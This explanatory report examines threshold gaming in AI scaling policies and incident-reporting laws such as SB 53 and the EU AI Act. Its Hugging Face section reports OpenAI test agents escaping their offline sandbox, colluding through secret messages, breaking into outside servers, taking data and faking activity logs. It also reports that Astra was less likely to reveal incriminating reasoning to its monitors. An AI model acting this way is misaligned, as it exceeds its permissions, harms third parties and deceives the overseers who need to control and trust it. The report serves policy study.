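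Every leading developer can justify continuing by pointing out that the others are continuing. If they all do this, none will ever pause, even if all of them would prefer to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) addresses this with a set of conditional promises, which apply once the company has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate AI research to a dramatic degree.

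| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a close lead or is close behind, with weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

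In its own argument, Anthropic treats the last situation as likely, and this is also when a pause would be most expensive. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that its promises don't cover. If it goes ahead and relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must approve the risk assessment.

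OpenAI had already included a similar exception in its 2025 framework. The framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

Anthropic announced and explained its change, so it was not threshold gaming in the usual sense. The company says it could have defined the later safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. That would have been much closer to gaming and harder for outsiders to notice. But openly repealing the pause has the same practical effect on it, because a company that can withdraw the response doesn't need to stay below the threshold that triggers it.

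### A Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber ability, the first of its models to reach that level. A model meets the definition if it can find unknown security flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

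On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

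OpenAI then gathered more evidence, which it described on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the test material during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

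OpenAI concluded that Astra met the definition. A company trying to avoid the rating could have argued that one browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems, but OpenAI began to act while it was still unsure, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. This is good evidence that a company's own threshold can affect what it does, even when responding takes substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

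The threshold was not the only cause of the slowdown, though. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident had already given OpenAI a reason to tighten its security.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after confirming the Critical rating. The framework allowed the release because OpenAI decided that its safeguards met the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also had safeguards outside the model to catch some of the rest, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work.

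The framework does not specify what refusal rate would be sufficient. Even after a company admits that a model crossed the threshold, it still has to judge whether its response is good enough. OpenAI's release-day *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Six days later, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

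### How hard the tests try

A model's score depends partly on how much effort the testers put into drawing out its abilities, which researchers call elicitation. One simple technique is to let the model try a task several times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a hard task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

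If the company had set its threshold at 50%, the model would be far below it with one attempt and far above it with ten. Which figure is fairer depends on whether an attacker can tell which attempt worked. Someone trying to break into a computer can, so the 89% from ten attempts is more realistic. Someone trying to make a weapon may not be able to tell good instructions from bad ones, and then the extra attempts help much less.

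In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its log of policy updates that some of its tests had not given the model several attempts or asked it to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A low score also does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because the model may underperform on the test.

Anthropic's first policy tried to limit testers' discretion with numbers. They had to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and leave a safety margin equivalent to scaling the model up sixfold. In 2024 the company replaced both rules with more general requirements to match the effort expected of a real attacker and estimate informally how much further development would improve the model.

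Anthropic explained that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to say how large the margin should be. Raman and colleagues instead recommend adequate safety margins because the estimates are so poor. Anthropic is probably right that a sixfold margin had no firm scientific basis. But outsiders can check whether the company kept to a number, even an arbitrary one, more easily than they can check an informal estimate.

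### What counts as crossing

The wording of a threshold leaves as much room for judgement as the tests do. Anthropic, for example, revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in five months to make its meaning clearer. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at double the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed much to research, and double the rate it would otherwise expect.

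Suppose progress has been equivalent to multiplying a model's training compute by 9 each year. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Now suppose progress from other sources slows, so the yearly factor would have fallen to 3 without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9. Two years at the slower rate would have given 3 × 3 = 9, so AI has doubled the speed of research. By Anthropic's definition, the model still has not crossed the threshold on this count, because overall progress is no faster than before.

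Anthropic added that clarification in July 2026. It argued that the threshold exists to catch runaway acceleration, and that if AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress might well continue at the same pace. The reasoning is coherent, but it means AI could be responsible for half of all progress in this way without crossing the threshold. Anthropic also has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

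In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That comparison was easier to make, so Anthropic did not have to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold before preparing the report.

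### When a company rewrites its threshold

The companies have a good case for changing rules written before they knew much about the risks. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, its models were essentially chat programs. The company included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, partly because it wanted some threshold while it learned more. A year later it concluded that the abilities it had described did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further tests. Under the original rule, it would have spent money and staff time on the wrong danger.

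Some early requirements also made the testing worse. Anthropic had promised a full round of tests every three months, but found that its teams rushed to finish them instead of improving their methods. Other revisions have made the policy stricter. In 2024 the company added a threshold for AI research, and in April 2026 it authorized the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews.

A revision deserves more suspicion if it loosens a rule that the company has just broken or is about to break. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The delay hardly mattered, and the explanation about rushed testing is plausible, but a company that wanted to escape a deadline could have given the same explanation. Anthropic also removed its promise to pause two weeks after saying that it was struggling to rule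 out that a model had reached the research threshold. The complete rewrite presumably took longer than two weeks to prepare, so the timing doesn't show that this difficulty led Anthropic to remove the promise.

On 18 August 2026, while OpenAI was still deciding how to rate Astra, it announced that it would revise its framework to cover training more fully. It then rated Astra under the existing definition of Critical. If it had changed the definition first, outsiders would have found it much harder to tell whether the rating was due to the model or to the new definition.

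Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the date it takes effect, with a list of the changes. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This process makes changes easy to see but does much less to prevent bad ones, because everyone with a vote is part of the company's own governance. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) now address their legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents.

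### Outside checks

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. All of these people may take the risks seriously, but they work for or direct a company that benefits from releasing the model.

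Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to assess the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including any disagreement, within 30 days.

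Anthropic can avoid this requirement by publishing a fuller report, which would be good because outsiders could then judge the evidence for themselves. It can also avoid the requirement by deciding that its model isn't highly capable, and that decision depends on the research threshold it has found so difficult to define. The trust can request a review, which partly closes this gap, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the reviewers before it acts. They receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it.

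In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding system, in which independent auditors would examine a whole company, including its internal use of models, decision records and unpublished test results. They point out that developers who give outsiders private information today can substantially influence the timing and scope of the review and whether its findings are published. An auditor who sees only the final scores can't tell whether the company ran a harder test and left it out.

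Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

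Better access would help most with elicitation. Auditors who can choose their own tests and see how the company ran its own could catch a missing technique or a score that depended on a single attempt. They could also compare planning documents with the dates of policy changes. Access would help less when a threshold is too lenient, because a company can follow a weak policy perfectly. Anthropic's annual third-party review has this limit because it checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies.

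A developer that chooses and pays its auditors could also look for ones that are easy to please. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and new ways of paying for audits. They also want a separate body, with government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

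## Incident thresholds and AI harms that accumulate below them

A capability threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards before a dangerous model hurts anyone. Incident-reporting laws apply later and require a developer to tell the government when something has gone badly enough wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

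### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, left each other messages on a shared server and searched other companies' systems for help with the test.

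On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next few days the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data. No human had told them to attack Hugging Face, and the attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the answers but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had found them.

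Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Neither company reported any injuries, and nothing they have disclosed suggests a loss close to $1 billion.

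California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told legislators that the case "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say which threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs one of the two committees at the hearing, mentioned several, including training compute, money, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage.

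### Which test the incident failed

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer has to report an event only if it involves a frontier model and counts as a "critical safety incident". This duty applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

It is unclear whether the incident met the frontier-model test, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved. OpenAI describes the research model that led the intrusion as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part. Bauer-Kahan said no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported soon afterwards that outside analysts already estimated the training compute of a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI, at more than 10²⁶ operations. The models in the July test may well have exceeded that level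 too. If they did not, SB 53 encourages OpenAI to report the incident but does not require it.

The definition of an incident is the clearer obstacle. It relies partly on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

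| Type of critical safety incident | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | No injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No injury, and no sign of a $1 billion loss |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury |
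| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, rule out the three types that require actual harm and doubt that the incident fits the fourth. They wrote in July, when it was not publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Mission Local reported that a later investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Deception is therefore easier to show now than it was in July.

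The fourth type excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, so the exclusion as worded does not cover its evaluation, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes that kind.

The remaining question is catastrophic risk. An autonomous cyberattack is on the law's list, but a breach with limited losses falls far short of $1 billion in damage. However, agents that can take over dozens of servers unaided could do much more harm at a power company, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". An official could reasonably decide either way. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their full reports, so he may not have had the evidence needed to decide. Arnold and Llerena point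 out that incident reports are supposed to provide such evidence.

The state would have learned little from a mandatory report anyway. The form requires the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained more than this.

### A gap in the law

Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI was gaming the threshold. The company did not plan the intrusion or limit the damage to avoid having to report it, and it disclosed its role voluntarily. The incident went unreported because it fell outside the legislators' definition of a reportable incident.

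A July 2025 draft of SB 53 described by the California State Assembly set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths, which legislators later lowered to 50 deaths or serious injuries. But to address opponents' concerns, they also limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Without that limit, the law might have covered a loss of control in which nobody was hurt. Lobbying for a narrower definition is different from staying just outside an existing one, but it can leave at least as much unreported.

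Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover incidents at Anthropic or similar ones at Meta. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. An outside contractor had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she meant this in the legal sense, that case also failed the law's frontier-model test.

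New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so these cases would probably have fallen outside their laws too. New York's law does require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act has a much lower bar for harm. Under Article 3, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

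- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies that provide the most powerful AI models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives them 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the type of harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

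In Europe, one death is enough to make an incident reportable, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A single injury can be reportable in California, but only if it results from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights. The European definition has no dollar figure for property damage, so a company can't calculate how to stay just below "serious harm", though it can still argue that the harm wasn't serious.

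The European rules may not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The code treats cyberattacks involving a model as potentially serious, but the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Arnold and Llerena expect this problem to grow, because developers' most capable models will often be ones they use only internally.

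### Two hundred frauds

Suppose that AI agents commit 200 separate frauds in a year, each costing $20 million:

200 × $20 million = $4 billion

Two hundred frauds of $20 million each would cost $4 billion, four times California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property loss. None would count as a catastrophe, because the law considers each incident separately and each loss is only 2% of the threshold. A single fraud of $1.1 billion could qualify.

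An aggregation rule might not solve this. Legislators could require each developer to add up a year's losses from frauds involving its models and report any total above $1 billion. But if the criminals' agents ran in equal numbers on models from five developers, each developer would count 40 frauds and $800 million in losses, and none would have to report. The Irish families who each dug a small part of one bog raised the same difficulty. In both cases, the harm adds up across parties who have no duty to count each other's share.

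A total for the whole industry would avoid this problem, but no developer could calculate it. A bank knows its own customers' losses, the police know about the cases victims report, and a developer can at best see suspicious activity on its own accounts. A public body would have to collect and match these records.

The type of conduct matters as well as the amount of damage. SB 53 counts a theft towards catastrophic risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Even a $2 billion fraud would probably fall outside the definition if a gang closely directed the AI agents that carried it out.

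Under the European definition, each $20 million fraud would probably be serious harm to property. The AI Office could receive 200 reports and add them up itself, so a low threshold for each event can partly substitute for an aggregation rule. Someone would still have to trace each fraud to a particular model. Criminals have reason to make that hard, and to keep each fraud too small to alarm a bank. They would be doing so to avoid the bank's controls rather than SB 53's threshold, since SB 53 places no reporting duty on them.

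### What resilience needs from triggers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should rely less on preventing AI harms in advance and more on noticing and correcting them. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over restricting who may have powerful models. In their view, restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and make any failure there more damaging.

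The Hugging Face incident offers them some support, because the defenders there benefited from a model with fewer restrictions. The company caught the intruders with its own AI-assisted monitoring. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

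A strategy of correcting harm works only if people find out about the harm while it is still small. Suppose AI fraud costs $50 million in its first six months and doubles every six months after that. Officials who respond when a half-year's losses reach $100 million would act in the second half-year, after total losses of $150 million. Officials who wait for $1 billion would act in the sixth, after total losses of $3.15 billion. They would then have only one year to find a remedy before half-yearly losses quadruple from $1.6 billion to $6.4 billion.

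Resilience therefore needs triggers that respond to small events and trends. It also needs someone who can compare reports from different companies and has the authority to act on them. SB 53 provides little of this, since most events that meet its definition would already be in the news. This is a problem for a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence for later policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and consider how officials should sort it.

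In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on changes in people and organisations. They urge institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

The weakness of this position is that slow institutions also correct mistakes slowly. A hospital may limit the harm from a bad model by taking five years to adopt AI, but a legislature won't limit harm by taking that long to amend a reporting law. Fraudsters and autonomous agents don't have to wait for either institution. The agents in July took only a few days to get from exposed passwords to dozens of servers.

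### Harm with no incident to report

Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that a catastrophe could develop from many smaller disruptions that make each other worse, as well as from the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. In the gradual scenario, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

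This directly challenges the resilience strategy, because the accumulating harms damage the institutions that are supposed to correct them. Voters who no longer trust the news, for instance, will find it harder to agree that a problem exists. Adding up dollar losses would miss this interaction. Two harms that each cost $100 million could together do far more than $200 million of damage if one disables the response to the other.

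Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe an even more gradual process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, this reason weakens, even if no AI system disobeys anyone.

Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages. Over 20 years, companies replace most of their workers with AI, and that share falls to a tenth. The government now depends much less on its citizens' earnings and may have less reason to listen to them. No one was defrauded or injured, and each company may have made a sensible decision, so there was no incident to report, even with a reporting threshold of $1.

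To catch harms that accumulate below incident thresholds, officials would have to watch the condition of the whole system. They might track how much government revenue comes from human work, or how many public decisions officials make without relying on AI. It would be hard to choose a level at which to respond, because automation has displaced workers many times before without taking political power away from people in general, and a falling wage share could have other causes.

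Both arguments are theoretical, and neither includes a measurement of how fast the harm is building up. One reply, based on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, is that slow harms give people more time to notice and respond. This reply is fairly strong for harms with clear victims, such as fraud. It is weaker for the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the people best placed to stop the change may benefit from it, while others lose influence as it continues.

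### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't. OpenAI had several before the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from a test environment meant to be offline. That month, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared server, and a security team closed one of the agents' routes and rebuilt the server. But the leaders of that response did not know that the agents' message board was significant, and the tests resumed. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

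If California had required a report within 15 days of such an escape, OpenAI's would have been due by about mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials. Someone at OpenAI would have had to decide in June how serious the escape was. The report still might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own staff had not understood the full significance of what they saw, and a state official reading a short summary could easily have missed it too.

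Other developers could also have checked their own tests sooner. Anthropic published its three cases nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and said the disclosure had prompted its search. This is probably the best evidence that near-miss reports would be useful, since one company's account quickly led another to find problems it had overlooked.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other aviation workers. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. An AI company worried about its competitors and share price may need stronger assurances than a pilot does before it reports.

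Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. The rules would apply even to models that the public can't use. They want regulators to be able to adjust the list, because a kind of event that is surprising today may be well understood in two years.

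A federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure shows how a lower threshold can still leave out the incidents it was meant to cover. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports of events that cause at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and of cases where a model hides its actions from monitoring or escapes control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it, even though the sponsors cited the attack as a reason for the law.

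Governor Gavin Newsom's September order also asked how California should define a reportable incident. In response, the state agency recommended independent testing, which can reveal a danger before any incident occurs. Testing doesn't replace reports from ordinary use, however, since the Hugging Face attack came as a surprise during testing. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

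### Too many reports

The main objection to lower thresholds is that officials would receive more reports than they could read. American financial institutions already file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, and a bank that fears criticism for missing something has a reason to report too much. AI developers would have a similar reason to report anything that might later look bad. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

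If an automated monitor had checked the 141,000 logs that Anthropic searched and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would have produced about 1,410 false alarms alongside the three real cases, or 470 for each. If developers sent every alarm to the state, officials could miss the real cases among the false ones.

This is a good reason for developers to investigate alarms before reporting them, but a weak reason to wait for 50 casualties. If Anthropic had first confirmed that a model had entered someone else's system, only three reports would have reached the state. Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to reduce the work. A company could send a brief notice while it deals with an incident and a full account later, or combine minor events in a periodic report. The law could require only basic facts about a wide range of events, and more demanding disclosures only for the worst.

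Companies may also look less carefully if each discovery creates a legal duty or a scandal. Anthropic searched its old logs voluntarily, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies submit some information in anonymous, aggregated form. They also propose minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by testing less.

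California is far from having too many reports. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked whether any had arrived through the state's new SB 53 portal. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but he did not mention any reports. From January 2027, the office must send legislators an annual anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might be left out under the current definition of such incidents.

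## Which designs resist gaming, and at what cost

Lowering a threshold, as critics of California's incident law propose, covers more events but also gives companies a new figure to stay under. Officials can instead change how the rule works by adding related parts together, using several measures, phasing in duties, averaging over time, keeping the threshold secret or disregarding it. Each remedy blocks only some ways of staying under a threshold.

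### Splitting, redesign and false records

An aggregation rule applies the threshold to a total, so splitting an action into smaller parts doesn't evade it. How hard the rule is to apply depends mainly on who holds the records. A bank can easily add up one customer's cash deposits for the day, and an AI developer can add up the compute it used in successive training runs. Adding up frauds committed with several developers' models is much harder, because nobody holds all the records.

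A rule that uses several measures is harder to design around, but how much harder depends on how it combines them. The first American limits on AI chips applied only to chips that reached both of two limits, so Nvidia could escape by lowering one figure. If a rule applies when a chip reaches either limit, the designer has to lower both figures. Even after officials added performance density, Nvidia could improve memory bandwidth, which they weren't measuring. A regulator can also combine several measures into one weighted score, as supervisors do for the world's largest banks, but a firm can then lower its score by cutting whichever item it needs least.

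None of these designs helps if the reported figures are false, so officials need a second record that is hard to falsify, such as the social security data that researchers used to check French employers' headcounts.

### Deciding case by case

Anti-avoidance rules and official discretion can deal with manoeuvres that nobody predicted. The American ban on structuring works this way, and so does the European Commission's power to designate an AI model that used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The drawback is that people can't always tell in advance whether they will be covered.

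Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what the law requires, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge to settle it afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more each time someone has to work out how they apply, so the better choice depends partly on how often that happens.

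If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply, both cost 130 in total for 30 cases. Above 30 cases, the rule is cheaper. American banks report millions of cash transactions a year, so a fixed threshold makes sense there. Far fewer AI models cross the compute thresholds, so officials could study each one. On this reasoning, case-by-case judgement suits frontier AI much better than it suits cash deposits.

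The comparison assumes that officials judge cases about as competently and honestly as they would write a rule. The lobbying over chip licences and the seizures of cash from lawful businesses suggest that this is a large assumption.

### Replacing the notch with a slope

Another approach keeps the published rule but removes the jump in consequences at the threshold. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a law smooth if a small change in the facts produces a small change in the legal result, and bumpy if a small change can make a huge difference or none. Negligence law is bumpy, because a driver who took barely enough care owes nothing, while one who took slightly less may owe the whole cost of an accident. Kolber argues that when the relevant facts vary gradually, lawmakers should have a good reason for making the consequences jump.

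Sharp thresholds often exist for a reason. If a duty starts at 50 employees, nobody needs to know whether a firm has 70 workers or 75. If the duty grew with every worker, every headcount would be worth disputing, and employers of all sizes would have a small incentive to understate theirs. Some duties, such as setting up a works council, also can't grow gradually, although the subsidy a firm pays the council can.

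A duty that rises gradually with a firm's size doesn't stop firms from splitting if small firms remain exempt. If a charge applies only to units beyond the first 100, a firm with 150 units can avoid it by splitting into two firms of 75. Charging for every unit would remove that incentive, but small firms would then face the paperwork that the threshold was meant to spare them.

### A line drawn at random

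Officials can also create a slope by making the line uncertain. Suppose a firm earns 1 for each unit of its size and owes a duty costing 3 if it is over the line. If the published line is 10, the firm does best to stop just short of it unless it can grow to about 13. If officials instead wait until the firm has chosen its size, they can draw the line at random between 8 and 12, with every point equally likely. A firm of size *x* in that range is then over the line with probability (*x* − 8) ÷ 4.

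| Size | Kept if the line is fixed at 10 | Chance of being caught by a random line | Kept on average with a random line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0% | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 25% | 8.25 |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | 47.5% | 8.48 |
| 10 | 7 | 50% | 8.5 |
| 11 | 8 | 75% | 8.75 |
| 12 | 9 | 100% | 9 |

A firm that grows from 9.9 to 10 loses almost 3 under the fixed line. When the line is random, each extra unit brings in 1 and adds 0.75 to the expected duty, so firms always gain by growing and would not cluster at any size.

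Spreading the line over a range works only if the range is wide enough. If the duty cost 6, each unit between 8 and 12 would add 1.5 to a firm's expected cost and only 1 to its earnings, so firms would stop at 8 and the cluster would reappear at the bottom of the range. To prevent that, officials would have to spread the line over more than 6 units.

A firm that cares only about averages would behave the same way under a random line as it would if officials charged it 0.75 for each unit between 8 and 12. The fixed charge would be fairer, since two firms of size 10 would pay the same. Randomness is therefore most useful when the response can't be divided, as when an inspector either visits a factory or doesn't. A tripwire force has the opposite effect to a random line, because it makes the response nearly certain at one known point.

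Officials also have to keep changing the secret threshold. If it stays fixed, a firm that reaches 9 without a response learns that the threshold is higher and can try 9.5 next year. Schelling described governments probing each other's commitments in much the same way.

### Secret weights and tests that people can fake

Keeping people uncertain about how a scheme rewards them can also stop them from concentrating on the easiest way to earn the reward. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) models a worker who divides effort between two tasks and knows better than the employer which one is easier. If the employer announces how much each task counts towards pay, the worker can favour the easier one.

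Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks and knows that one will pay 2 an hour and the other nothing, but not which. Spending all ten hours on one task earns either 20 or 0, while spending five on each earns 10 for certain. If each task is equally likely to be the paid one, both choices average 10, so a worker who dislikes risk will split the time.

Ederer and his co-authors find that an opaque scheme is more likely to beat an open one when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker is quite averse to risk and only slightly prefers one task. Opacity makes the worker bear more risk for the same total effort, and the employer normally has to compensate the worker for that. It would have little effect on a worker who didn't mind risk.

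In *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022), Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta ask how a regulator should design a test if the person taking it can secretly alter what it measures, at some cost. They conclude that the regulator should demand more than the standard it cares about.

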